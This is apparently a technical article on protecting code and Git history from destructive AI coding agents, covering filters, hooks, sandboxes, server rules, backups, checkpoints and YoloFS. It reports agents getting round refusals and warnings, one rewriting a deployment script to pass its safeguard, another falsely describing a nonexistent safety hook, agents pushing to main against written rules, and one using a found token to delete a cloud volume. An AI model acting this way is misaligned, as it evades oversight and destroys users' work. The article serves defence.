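A command filter compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. Most harnesses come with one. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 built-in rules in Claude Code, 120 in Codex, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. Users can usually add their own patterns, so blocking `git clean` takes a line or two.

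Filters that check command text miss other commands that have the same effect. They also can't distinguish a deletion that removes a build folder from one that removes the only copy of something. In 52 of the reports, a filter failed because it checked the command's text and not its effect.

A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before each tool call. According to Bui, a hook in OpenDev receives the details of the call and can block or change it. A hook can check more than the command. For example, it could look for uncommitted changes before a hard reset and block the reset only if it finds any. Somebody has to write and maintain the hook, and set it up in every harness used on the project.

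Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook blocked 13 of the 19 recursive deletions and all four force-pushes. It may have been right to allow the other six deletions. Its pattern for detecting hard resets had a gap, and it blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. The same false alarm recurred weeks later. The results come from one person's repository, so they can't establish how well hooks work in general, and nobody knows how many of the 17 blocked commands would have destroyed anything.

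Still, a simple hook looks worthwhile. In the reported Git losses, the agents mostly ran plain `git reset --hard`, `git restore`, `git checkout` and `git clean`, which are easy to match. A hook that blocked these commands would probably have saved a good deal of uncommitted work, even if a determined attacker could get around it in seconds.

An agent may try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model can block risky commands. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the environment returned a warning instead, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A refusal should therefore offer a safe alternative. For a blocked hard reset, the message could suggest `git reset --keep` or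 stashing the changes first. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests, agents corrected their mistakes at once when a check explained exactly what was wrong, though those mistakes were about wording and outdated counts, not deletion.

OpenDev combines written rules, limits on which tools each agent gets, approval prompts, a blocklist and hooks. Bui calls these five layers independent, so that if one fails, the others still work. The software for each layer does run independently, but the layers are less independent in which mistakes they catch. The prompts, the blocklist and many hooks all check the same line of text, so a command that gets past one because it looks harmless will often get past the other two.

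A user should also test a hook by running the blocked command in a throwaway repository, rather than trust the agent's word that it works. In issue 34327, Claude Code described a safety hook that had never existed. Hooks and filter settings also belong somewhere the agent can't write, because in the project folder they are usually files it can edit. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing the editor's security settings, and in one of OpenAI's simulations Astra rewrote a deployment script to get past its safeguard.

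## Protecting Git history from the agent that uses it

Prompts, written rules and filters all let some destructive commands through, so Git history needs protection that doesn't depend on them. The four protections to set up are automatic pushes of unfinished work, a `.git` folder that the agent can't write to, a server that doesn't allow commits to be dropped, and a second repository that collects its own copies. That order makes sense because a server can only protect work that has already been committed and pushed.

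### Push unfinished work automatically

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises Codex users to start each task with a clean `git status` and to commit often. People forget, though, and many don't want half-finished work on a branch that colleagues read. A scheduled job can save the work to a separate branch instead:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -e
cd "$HOME/work/shop"
tmp=$(mktemp -d)
export GIT_INDEX_FILE="$tmp/index"
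git read-tree HEAD
git add -A
tree=$(git write-tree)
prev=$(git rev-parse -q --verify refs/remotes/origin/wip/laptop || true)
commit=$(git commit-tree "$tree" -p HEAD ${prev:+-p "$prev"} -m "Work in progress")
git push -q origin "$commit:refs/heads/wip/laptop"
rm -r "$tmp"
```

The script fills a temporary staging area with every file that Git doesn't ignore, turns the result into a commit, and pushes it to a branch named `wip/laptop`. It doesn't change the developer's files, real staging area or current branch.

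Each of these commits has the previous one as a parent, so the branch keeps every earlier state and the job never needs to force a push. A simpler script might force-push only the latest state. If an agent emptied a file, the script's next run would then replace the last good copy with the empty one.

If the job runs every ten minutes, a mistaken `git restore .` destroys about ten minutes of work instead of three days' worth. The system's scheduler should start the job, because the agent may skip it or have no network access.

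The job uploads every untracked file that Git doesn't ignore, including any password file missing from `.gitignore`, so it's worth checking that list before the first run. Some hosts start a build for every push, so the build settings may need to exclude `wip/` branches.

A custom reference such as `refs/wip/laptop` would keep these commits out of the branch list, and ordinary clones wouldn't download them. But the server rules described below don't cover such references, so a branch is the safer choice.

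### Make `.git` read-only for the agent

A sandbox can let an agent edit the project but not the `.git` folder inside it. Then `rm -rf .git`, `git stash drop`, `git branch -D` and the commands that expire the reflog all fail.

A read-only `.git` also blocks `git reset --hard`, `git restore .` and `git checkout -- .`, the commands behind many of the reported losses. Git must create a lock file inside `.git` before these commands change any project file, so they fail and even unstaged edits survive. A read-only `.git` doesn't stop `git clean`, which needs no lock, or an agent that deletes or overwrites project files directly.

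Harnesses differ a lot in what they protect by default.

| Harness | Read-only parts of `.git` in the sandbox | Can the agent commit there? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | All of it | No |
| Zed's own agent | All of it | No |
| Claude Code, once the user turns the sandbox on | `hooks` and `config` | Yes |
| Cursor | `hooks`, `config` and `info/attributes` | Yes |
| Docker Sandboxes, with the default direct mount | None | Yes |

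Codex also protects the real Git directory when `.git` is a pointer file, as in a worktree. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that the built-in `:workspace` profile keeps `.git` read-only, so a user who writes a custom permission profile should build on it. Full-access mode removes the protection.

Zed, a code editor with its own agent, is stricter. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, users can't approve writes to Git's data by a command running in the sandbox, though they can approve running a command outside it. The sandbox doesn't cover other companies' agents running inside Zed.

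Claude Code and Cursor protect a few files in `.git`, but commits, branches and reflogs stay writable. Anthropic explains that a command that could edit the protected files could plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. The list in Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* presumably has the same purpose. One Cursor user complains in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* that after an update the agent ran `git reset` and `git checkout` in sandbox mode without asking. This is to be expected with these settings, since sandboxed commands run automatically and can write to most of `.git`.

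Claude Code users can close the gap with a project settings file, `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Edit(/.git/**)"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyWrite": ["./.git"] }
  }
}
```

The `denyWrite` line applies to shell commands, and the `Edit` rule applies to Claude Code's built-in file tools, which run outside the sandbox. The other settings stop Claude Code from silently running without a sandbox or retrying a blocked command outside it. Otherwise, such a retry would run without a prompt in the mode that bypasses permissions.

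Worktrees need more care because Claude Code lets a sandboxed agent in a worktree write to the main repository's `.git` so that it can commit. A quick test in either case is to ask the agent to run `git tag probe`, which should fail.

### What a read-only `.git` costs

An agent that can't write to `.git` can't commit. When OpenAI added this protection to Codex in August 2025, it noted that `git commit` would fail by default and Codex would have to ask for permission. In *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access*, a Codex user describes having to run Git by hand, approve the same thing repeatedly, or grant more access than intended. The user's solution was a small tool that lets Codex view changes, prepare branches and commit named files, but not run other Git commands.

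makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* recommends settings that look strict but let every `git` command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's permission rules still apply there, but the operating system no longer protects the history. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the work, and note that repeated requests to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off.

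A partly restricted agent can also leave a command half finished. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a Cursor user shares the agent's account of a `git stash -u` that the sandbox interrupted. Git had already moved an untracked file into the stash, and the agent then dropped the stash to clean up. The agent called this irreversible, but the dropped stash was probably still recoverable.

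A separate clone is usually better for an agent that needs to commit. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes a clone mode in which the agent gets its own repository and can only read the developer's. The agent can commit and rebase in its clone, or even destroy it, and the developer fetches the branches worth keeping. Anyone with a working sandbox can do the same by running `git clone --no-hardlinks` and limiting the agent to the new folder. The option makes Git copy the stored objects, which a local clone otherwise shares on disk with the original.

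The clone starts without the developer's uncommitted edits or ignored files, and removing a Docker sandbox deletes any work that nobody has fetched or pushed. The clone also doesn't protect the server. Docker copies remotes such as `origin` into the clone and by default forwards the developer's SSH agent, the program that holds unlocked SSH keys, so the AI agent may still be able to force-push under the developer's name.

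### Make the server refuse lost history

On a Git server that you run yourself, three settings in the server's copy of the repository do most of the work:

```sh
git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git config receive.denyDeletes true
git config core.logAllRefUpdates true
```

`receive.denyNonFastForwards` makes the server reject any push that would remove commits from an existing branch, even if the push uses `--force`. `receive.denyDeletes` makes it reject any push that would delete a branch. Both settings apply only to branches, so a push can still move or delete a tag.

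The last setting turns on reflogs, which Git leaves off by default in bare repositories, the kind without working files that servers normally use. If someone switches off the other rules and force-pushes, the reflog shows where the branch pointed before. It doesn't help if someone deletes the branch, because Git deletes the reflog too.

Hosting services such as GitHub and GitLab offer protected branches, and GitHub also has rulesets, which apply similar rules to a group of branches. The rule for `main` should block force-pushes and deletions, and perhaps require a pull request. The rule for the `wip/` branches should also block force-pushes and deletions, but it shouldn't require a pull request, because that would stop the scheduled job from pushing.

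All of these rules have somebody who can override them, and the agent may hold that person's credentials.

| Protection | Who can override it | When the agent can too |
|---|---|---|
| `receive.denyNonFastForwards` and `receive.denyDeletes` | Anyone who can edit the repository's settings on the server | Its SSH key opens a full shell on the server |
| Reflogs on the server | Anyone who can edit files there | The same |
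| Protected branch or ruleset | Repository administrators and accounts with permission to bypass the rule | It pushes from one of those accounts or has an administrator's token |
| `pre-push` hook on the laptop | Anyone who can run `git push` there | Always, by adding `--no-verify` |

People are most likely to go wrong with protected branches. Karakun points out that an agent normally pushes with the developer's credentials, so the server treats it as the developer. The agent can therefore bypass any branch protection rule that the developer's account can bypass. A token with administrator rights can usually also switch the rule off through the host's API.

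Giving the agent its own account with no bypass rights fixes this, but only if the agent can't also find the developer's token. The agent in the PocketOS case found a powerful token in an unrelated file. Claude Code's sandbox can remove `GITHUB_TOKEN` from the environment of shell commands and stop them from reading `~/.ssh`, but Anthropic says the sandbox hides only the credentials the user lists. Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so the agent has to ask before it can push.

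A developer who works alone may want to push straight to `main` but not let an agent do it. To allow this, the Karakun developer wrote a `pre-push` hook, which is a script that Git runs before each push. Claude Code and Codex set environment variables in every command they run, and the hook blocks the push if it finds one of these variables. Unlike a filter on the agent's commands, the hook also blocks a push made from inside a script.

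Before adding the hook, the developer had tested a written rule requiring pull requests, using a made-up emergency in which production was down. The agent pushed to `main` anyway in 2 of 7 runs. With the hook in place, `main` was untouched in all 18 runs. A rule on the server is still needed, because the agent could have bypassed the hook by passing `--no-verify` or clearing the variable, and a program that pushes through a Git library never runs the hook.

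Server rules that preserve old commits don't check what new ones contain. The commit that deleted 11,632 of Bob's files was an ordinary addition to the branch, so the rule against force-pushes didn't block it. The rule did block the repair, and Erik had to turn off branch protection to force the branch back. Bob now has a hook that checks every outgoing commit and by default blocks any that deletes more than 50 files.

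Adding a commit that restored the files would have been a better way to repair the branch. It needs no force push, and the agent's old copy would have lacked the server's newest commit, so Git would have rejected the push that brought the bad commits back.

### Keep a second repository that pulls

Server rules fail if the agent gets an administrator's token, so the history also needs a backup somewhere else. The backup should pull from the main repository with a read-only credential. If the laptop where the agent runs pushed to the backup instead, the agent could probably force-push there too.

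A mirror made with `git clone --mirror` is a poor backup. According to Git's manual, each update overwrites all of the mirror's references with those of the source. If a force-push removes commits from `main`, the mirror's `main` loses them at the next update. With `--prune`, the update also deletes any branch that no longer exists in the source. The old commits remain in the mirror only as unreachable objects, which Git will eventually delete.

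Setting up a mirror as a remote on the laptop is riskier still. Git's developers warned that an unintended push overwrites or deletes references in the mirror, and that an unintended fetch can overwrite local branches.

Dated references avoid this because each update uses new names. On the backup machine, `git init --bare /srv/backup/shop.git` creates an empty repository, and a scheduled script fills it every hour:

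```sh
#!/bin/sh
cd /srv/backup/shop.git || exit 1
stamp=$(date -u +%Y%m%dT%H%MZ)
git fetch --no-tags "$SERVER" \
  "refs/heads/*:refs/backup/$stamp/heads/*" \
  "refs/tags/*:refs/backup/$stamp/tags/*"
```

`$SERVER` is the main repository's address. The fetch at 11:30 on December 4, 2026 saves `main` as `refs/backup/20261204T1130Z/heads/main`, and no later fetch writes to that name. If an agent deletes the whole repository on the server, the next fetch fails and the earlier references stay.

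### A force-push at noon

Suppose the script runs at half past every hour, and the server has no rule against force-pushes. At noon, an agent force-pushes an outdated copy of the project to `main`.

| Time | What happens | Commits in the server's `main` | Newest copy in the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | The backup fetches | 200 | 200 commits |
| 11:45 | A colleague pushes two commits | 202 | 200 commits |
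| 12:00 | The agent force-pushes its outdated copy | 150 | 200 commits |
| 12:30 | The backup fetches again | 150 | 150 commits, with the 11:30 copy still under its own name |

The force-push removed 52 commits from the server's branch, and the backup has 50 of them. A developer who can read the backup restores those with two commands, where `$BACKUP` is the backup repository's address:

```sh
git fetch "$BACKUP" refs/backup/20261204T1130Z/heads/main:refs/heads/restored
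git push origin restored:main
```

The developer doesn't need to force the push, because the restored history begins with the agent's 150 commits. If the agent had rewritten those commits, or someone had pushed new work since noon, Git would reject the push. The developer would then push `restored` as a separate branch and merge the two branches.

The backup never had the two commits from 11:45. They are probably still in the colleague's clone, and pushing from there would restore all 52 commits at once. Otherwise, they can be found through the server's reflog, if somebody enabled it. Hourly fetches can miss up to an hour of pushed commits, and fetching more often adds little load. The backup also lacks any work that nobody had pushed, unless the scheduled job had sent it to a `wip/` branch, which the backup also copies.

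An ordinary mirror would have had the same 200 commits at 11:30, but at 12:30 its `main` would have dropped to 150.

Dated references take up little space because Git stores each commit only once, however many names point to it. But a project with 12 branches gains 288 of them a day if a set is made hourly, so it is sensible to delete most of the sets after a few days and keep one set per day for some months. That clean-up should run on the backup machine, under an account the agent can't use.

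### Bundles

A Git bundle is a single file that contains references and the objects they need. Git's manual describes using bundles for both full and incremental backups. This command, run in the backup repository, writes everything in it to a file:

```sh
git bundle create /srv/bundles/shop-20261204.bundle --all
```

A later force-push can't change a Git bundle file. `git bundle list-heads` lists the bundle's references, and `git fetch` can read from it as it would from a server. The file is easy to copy to another company's storage, including storage that locks files against deletion. Without such a lock, anyone who can write to the folder containing the bundle can delete it.

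Each full bundle contains the whole history, so 30 daily bundles of a 500 MB repository take about 15 GB. An incremental bundle contains only the commits since an earlier backup and cannot be restored without that backup. `git bundle verify` checks whether the current repository has the commits that a bundle builds on.

A bundle made on a laptop with `--all` includes only the newest stash, because bundles leave out the reflog.

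### What Git still leaves out

Ignored files never reach the server, the dated references or the bundles, and a read-only `.git` doesn't protect them. Forcing Git to add a file such as `.env` would back it up, but would also put its passwords in the history of every clone. An encrypted backup or a password manager is a better place for it.

Git doesn't protect databases. A repository often contains the scripts that create a database's tables, but those scripts can't restore the records. If the database is a file in the project folder, committing it is unreliable because Git may copy it in the middle of a write. The contents of large files can also be missing from the repository if the project uses Git LFS, an extension that stores them elsewhere and keeps only pointers in Git.

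Unstaged edits are still at risk between runs of the scheduled job. If the developer writes a function at 2:01 and the agent overwrites the file at 2:08, a job that runs at 2:00 and 2:10 saves only the damaged version.

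## Agent checkpoints and filesystem snapshots

Git can't restore an ignored file, or an edit that an agent overwrote before anyone staged it, but a checkpoint or filesystem snapshot may contain both. Checkpoints often record only changes made with the harness's own editing tools, whereas snapshots save files regardless of which program changed them.

### How harnesses make checkpoints

Claude Code copies a file just before one of its editing tools changes it, and keeps the copies under `~/.claude`. To undo something, the user types `/rewind`, picks an earlier prompt, and chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both.

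When the agent changes a file through the shell, for example with `sed -i`, Claude Code makes no copy. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a rewind can still undo the shell's change if an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation. So if an `rm` command deletes ten files, a rewind may bring back the two that the agent had edited earlier but not the other eight. Somebody who sees two files return could easily think the undo had restored all ten.

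Anthropic lists some smaller gaps:

- A rewind skips symbolic links and hard links, which are extra names for a file. The package manager pnpm puts hard-linked files into projects.
- It normally misses the user's own edits and those of other sessions, unless they are in files that the current session also edited.
- It can fail with "No files were restored" if Claude Code has already deleted the old copies. A setting called `cleanupPeriodDays` makes it keep them longer.

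Cursor makes a checkpoint at every prompt that leads the agent to change code, according to *Cursor 3*, a thread on its forum. Cursor describes the checkpoints as local, separate from Git and limited to the agent's changes, and it cleans them up automatically. They survive a restart, but deleting a chat also deletes its checkpoints, according to *Checkpoint storage question*, an older thread. It is therefore a mistake to delete chats after a bad session, when the checkpoints may still be needed to undo the agent's changes.

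It is safest to assume that Cursor's checkpoints do not cover shell commands. The Cursor user whose whole folder disappeared in March 2025 restored a checkpoint and got back only the two files edited in that conversation.

Cline, a coding agent that runs inside an editor, saves checkpoints in a "shadow" Git repository separate from the project's own. Cline's *Checkpoints* explains that the agent commits the current state of the project's files there after every tool use, including shell commands, so a checkpoint captures changes no matter which program made them. The commits take time and disk space, so *Checkpoints* suggests turning the feature off in very large repositories if it causes problems.

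Cline also tells users that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", and recommends checkpoints as a reason to approve commands automatically. That is too optimistic, because checkpoints cover only the project and can miss changes even there. Cline saves the files only after a command runs. If a developer edits `app.py` by hand between the agent's commands, and the next command is `git restore .`, the edit is discarded before any checkpoint has saved it.

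Cline's checkpoints include files that Git doesn't track, but they may not include ignored files. Roo Code, a harness derived from Cline, leaves anything listed in `.gitignore` out of its checkpoints. Before relying on checkpoints to restore `.env`, a user should test them with a dummy ignored file.

Other harnesses also use a shadow repository but save at different times. IBM's coding agent, Bob, makes a checkpoint when a task begins and before each file edit, but not before running commands. Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent with an opt-in feature that saves the working directory at the start and end of each turn.

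| Harness | When it saves | Does it cover shell commands? | Where it keeps the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt, for files its editing tools change | Only in files that an editing tool also changed | `~/.claude` |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Probably not | The application's local data |
| Cline | After every tool use | Yes, within the project | A shadow repository in the editor's storage |
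| IBM Bob | At the start of a task and before file edits | Only back to the last of those checkpoints | A shadow repository |
| Docker's agent | At the start and end of each turn | Yes, within the working directory | A shadow repository in the agent's data folder |

Deleting the home directory normally deletes these checkpoint stores too, but a sandbox that lets commands write only to the project protects a store outside it. Replit's separate backup of Git history is safer still. According to Replit's *Git disaster recovery*, a user can restore a project from it if `.git` becomes corrupted.

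### When checkpoints cause the problem

Two of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are about Cline's shadow repository. In issue 9631, the repository became corrupted and the user had no way to repair it. Every workspace on the machine depended on the same system, so restoring stopped working in all of them. Users who occasionally make a throwaway edit and then restore the checkpoint before it may discover such a fault before they lose real work.

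In issue 8273, Cline renamed a project's `.git` folder to `.git_disabled` while editing. Something interrupted it before it could restore the name, so the project appeared to have no history. Roo Code's documentation describes the same temporary renaming for repositories inside the project. Git treats a folder with its own `.git` as a separate repository and doesn't store the files in it, so the harness has to hide that `.git` to save those files.

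No history is lost at that point, and renaming the folder back should be enough to restore the repository. But an agent that finds no repository may then create a new one with `git init`, or mistake `.git_disabled` for clutter and delete it. Gemini CLI deleted a folder called `.git.bak` during a similar clean-up. Anyone whose history is missing should search for `.git_disabled` before trying anything else.

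Restoring a checkpoint can also remove files. In *Checkpoint failed and deleted multiple files*, a Cursor user reports losing six files this way and recovering them one at a time, by creating an empty file with each old name and opening its timeline. The user then restored an earlier checkpoint and lost all six again. This is one person's account and doesn't include steps to reproduce the problem, but copying the project folder before any restore is a simple precaution.

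Another risk is turning off Cursor's dialog about overwriting uncommitted changes. After the incident in which 45 edited files reverted, Cursor's staff asked the user in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* whether they had seen this dialog. It has a "Don't show again for this agent" option, and the staff thought clicking it could let later operations run silently.

### Public reports of recovery

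Hapuarachchi's *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* looked for evidence that recovery features work in real use. It covered eight recovery mechanisms across 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 programs for running agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. The search ended on November 9, 2026, and found 128 reports of real use, none for a research prototype.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries | Other results |
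|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 | 13 partial, 13 failed |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 | Some attempts also discarded the user's work |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | 9 failed |
| Logs used for recovery | 25 | 7 | None failed |
| All eight mechanisms | 128 | 19 | 54 partial, 45 failed, 10 unclear |

The rollback row is the relevant one for recovering deleted files. "Resuming from a checkpoint" mostly means restarting an interrupted session. Users typically complained that a session restarted without its settings, or only after they had deleted old lock files by hand, which is annoying but doesn't lose any work.

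Some rollbacks lost work or missed edits. A user of Aider, another coding agent, ran `/undo` to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, a revert undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents, and Claude Code has the same gap. Logs were more useful for recovery, as they were for the developer whose history `git filter-repo` rewrote.

The study doesn't show that undo fails 14 times out of 15, because for 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which overrepresent failures. It also counts each system at most once per mechanism, so the 15 rollback reports come from 15 different systems, and a harness with millions of users counts the same as an obscure one.

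AI agents did most of the sorting of evidence into categories. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked separately and agreed on the strength of the evidence in 298 of 400 cases. For 35 reports, they agreed that somebody had used the mechanism but disagreed about whether it had worked. AI agents also settled these disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every label against its source, but no second person did so independently.

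The line between a partial recovery and a failure is therefore uncertain. Users can test for each kind of failure, so the kinds are more useful than the counts.

### Copy-on-write snapshots

On many filesystems, overwriting a file destroys its old contents. A copy-on-write filesystem writes the new data to a free part of the disk and reuses the old space only when nothing refers to it. A snapshot is a record that keeps referring to the old data, so taking one copies almost no data.

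A snapshot of a 40 GB work folder takes up very little space at first. If an agent then overwrites 2 GB and deletes another 5 GB, the snapshot grows to about 7 GB, because the filesystem keeps the old data. Deleting files therefore doesn't free any space while a snapshot still contains them. An agent told to free space on a full disk may work this out and try to delete the snapshots.

ZFS and Btrfs are two widely used copy-on-write filesystems. An administrator can save a work folder with one command:

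```sh
# ZFS
zfs snapshot tank/work@before-agent

# Btrfs, as a read-only snapshot
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /home/ana/work /snapshots/work-before-agent
```

Here `tank/work` is a ZFS dataset and `/home/ana/work` is a Btrfs subvolume. Each filesystem can snapshot these units separately, but not an ordinary folder. The commands leave out any dataset or subvolume nested inside the one they snapshot.

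To restore one file, the user copies it out of the snapshot. On ZFS the snapshot is in a hidden folder, `.zfs/snapshot/before-agent`, at the top of the dataset. On Btrfs it looks like a normal folder.

Copying files out of a snapshot is usually better than rolling back the whole dataset. `zfs rollback` discards the user's later work and, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the evidence of what went wrong. Rolling back past a newer snapshot also requires deleting that snapshot.

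A snapshot saves every file in the dataset or subvolume, while some checkpoints leave out ignored files or the user's own edits. Only a ZFS snapshot could bring back the `.git.bak` folder that Gemini CLI deleted. The main drawback is that each of these filesystems has its own disk format, so somebody with an ordinary ext4 disk has to move the data first.

### Who can delete a snapshot

On ZFS, only the administrator can delete a snapshot by default. The administrator can give another user that permission with `zfs allow`. The `zfs hold` command blocks deletion until somebody releases the hold. This protects well against a careless command, but an agent with administrator rights can release the hold.

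On Btrfs, the delete command normally requires administrator rights as well, unless the disk is mounted with the option `user_subvol_rm_allowed`. But a Btrfs snapshot is also a folder, and its files keep their owners. If the snapshot is writable and the agent can reach it, `rm -rf` can empty it. The `-r` option in the command above makes the snapshot read-only, but the owner of its top folder can turn that setting off. Snapshots should therefore be kept in a folder that only the administrator can enter.

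An agent may have administrator rights that nobody meant to give it. Passwordless `sudo` provides them, and access to Docker is often enough. Zhong and colleagues list a report that Codex ran Docker commands without confirmation, which in effect gave it full control of the machine. You can test whether snapshots are protected by creating a throwaway one and asking the agent to delete it.

### The cost of saving after every command

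Taking a snapshot every ten minutes can lose as much work as running a Git job every ten minutes. Saving before and after every command would nearly eliminate that loss, and two research systems show that this can be done with little overhead.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's commands in a container stored on ZFS. After each tool call, the system takes a ZFS snapshot of the files and saves the memory of the running programs, recording only what has changed. It can do much of this while the harness waits for the model's next response.

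The researchers replayed the same recorded agent sessions with different ways of saving to compare how much time each added. On nine system administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to completion time, while saving everything in full each time added 20%. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3% and full saves added 59%.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to save and restore states for agents that try many solutions and back out of those that fail. The system saves a state in 10.83 milliseconds, while the model is responding, and restores one in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the older systems tested, and between 1% and 2% with DeltaBox. It helps that a typical step in the tests changed only about 0.005% of the data on disk.

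DeltaBox deletes saved states once the agent's search can no longer return to them. That is sensible for a search, but a developer may want one of those states a week later, so DeltaBox isn't a substitute for a backup.

Most developers don't need to save running programs, and ordinary snapshots are fast enough for files alone. Dong and colleagues put the time for a snapshot with Btrfs or the Linux disk manager LVM at 10 to 100 milliseconds. At that speed, one snapshot per tool call would add 3 to 30 seconds to a session with 300 calls. A hook could take a snapshot before each shell command. On ZFS, the administrator can let the developer's account create snapshots but not destroy them, so the hook doesn't need a powerful credential.

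### How YoloFS holds back changes

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem designed for agents. It applies the agent's changes to the user's files only if the user accepts them. It runs on top of an existing filesystem, so the disk doesn't need to be reformatted. Hooks in Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini send the agent's shell commands through it.

A command running in YoloFS can read and change files and folders as usual. When it opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, and the command changes the copy. A deletion only marks the path as absent. For a rename, YoloFS records that the new path leads to the old file, without copying anything. Programs outside YoloFS still see the originals. If the agent runs `rm -rf ~`, its later commands see an empty home directory, but the user's files are still there.

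YoloFS records these changes in an append-only journal. Each entry includes what the path pointed to before the change. After every command, YoloFS adds a marker that serves as a snapshot. It then uses the entries since the previous marker to give the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.

The agent can return to any of these snapshots without erasing anything. Suppose snapshot 1 follows a successful build, and snapshot 2 follows a clean-up script that deletes `docs` and rewrites `config.json`. The agent goes back to snapshot 1 to recover the documentation. YoloFS restores the earlier files and adds an entry for the move, but keeps the entries and file copies for snapshot 2. If the new `config.json` turns out to be right, the agent can return to snapshot 2. An ordinary ZFS rollback would have erased that state.

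Only the user can finish a session. `yolo review` lists the changes, `yolo commit` applies them to the real files, and `yolo abort` discards them. YoloFS's Linux kernel code blocks commits from any process inside the agent's environment. The agent can't access the real files or the journal either, because its commands run with YoloFS as their entire filesystem.

This protection ends with the commit, which overwrites or deletes the originals, so it is a good idea to take an ordinary snapshot just before committing a large set of changes. An abort clears the journal and the stored copies, including any good work from the session.

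Restoring a snapshot can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS also has access rules. By default, it prompts the user before a command opens anything in the home directory. The user can allow access, deny it, or let the agent read a file but not change it. Each rule applies to a path, so it works no matter which command the agent uses.

### Testing YoloFS

The first experiment tested Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. The researchers asked the agent to run a linter, which checks code for mistakes, or to build a package, and didn't tell it to look for damage. The command also deleted source files or overwrote settings. The code that did this was sometimes easy to see in a short script, sometimes several scripts deep, and sometimes in a compiled program whose source code the agent didn't have.

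Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, but Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox without showing what they would delete.

YoloFS kept the original files safe in all 11 tasks. In eight of them, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and undid it on its own. After one packaging command, for example, it saw that the source folder, the README and the license were missing. It returned to the previous snapshot and then traced the cause through three levels of scripts.

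In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job:

- A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder.
- An installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults.
- A tool for fixing configuration files reset them.

YoloFS still had the originals, so the user could recover them by rejecting the changes. But the user would have to notice the problem during the review.

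The reported losses mostly resemble these three tasks, because the agent itself chose the destructive command and apparently thought it was right. An agent that runs `git restore .` to undo an abandoned idea expects edits to disappear, so a list of changed files may not alarm it. Damage was also easy to spot in the experiment because each project had 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, a Linux kernel work session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. YoloFS needed 3.5 extra seconds for that, but nobody could review so many files one by one. A user with a long list should probably check the deletions first.

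The second experiment tested whether YoloFS interferes with simple tasks. It used 112 of them, such as reading, copying, deleting or searching for files inside and outside the project.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Times the user had to respond, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

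YoloFS never interrupted work inside the project. A program simulated the user and approved every request, so the experiment counted interruptions but didn't test whether people make better decisions with YoloFS.

The code is public, but few people can use it for now because it supports only versions 6.8 and 7.0 of the Linux kernel. On other systems, a separate clone for the agent gives some of the same protection, because the developer still decides which changes to bring back into the main project.

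### Changes on other systems

None of these local copies can reverse what an agent has done on another computer. If the agent force-pushes from inside YoloFS, the server's branch changes at once, and `yolo abort` doesn't change it back. The same is true of a request to delete a cloud volume, as in the PocketOS case. Even on a single laptop, `yolo abort` can't undo changes the agent makes through a database server that was running before the agent started, because that server writes its data outside YoloFS.

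Other recovery systems have this limit. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns both the project folder and the agent's conversation to an earlier point but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

Planarian can undo some remote changes by passing the agent's database requests through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the database. The proxy saves the old values of the affected rows, lets the change go ahead, and then records which rows it touched. All three steps form one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. To roll back, the proxy reverses the changes, starting with the latest. It refuses any request it can't reverse. In a test on 50 database tasks, the proxy and the local snapshots together added 3% to completion time.

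Guo and colleagues have built this only for SQL databases so far, and their design assumes that nobody else changes the same data before it is restored. If a customer updates a booking after the agent does, restoring the old value could erase the customer's change. The proxy also can't reverse requests that bypass it, such as those from an agent that finds a token on disk and contacts the service directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

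Hapuarachchi examined 38 harnesses and other systems in practical use and found none that could reverse an agent's changes to outside services in this way.

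## Immutable and append-only backups

Local copies can't reverse a deletion on somebody else's server, so backups there have to be protected from deletion requests. Immutable storage prevents anyone from deleting a backup until a set date, while append-only storage lets the client add backups but not delete them.

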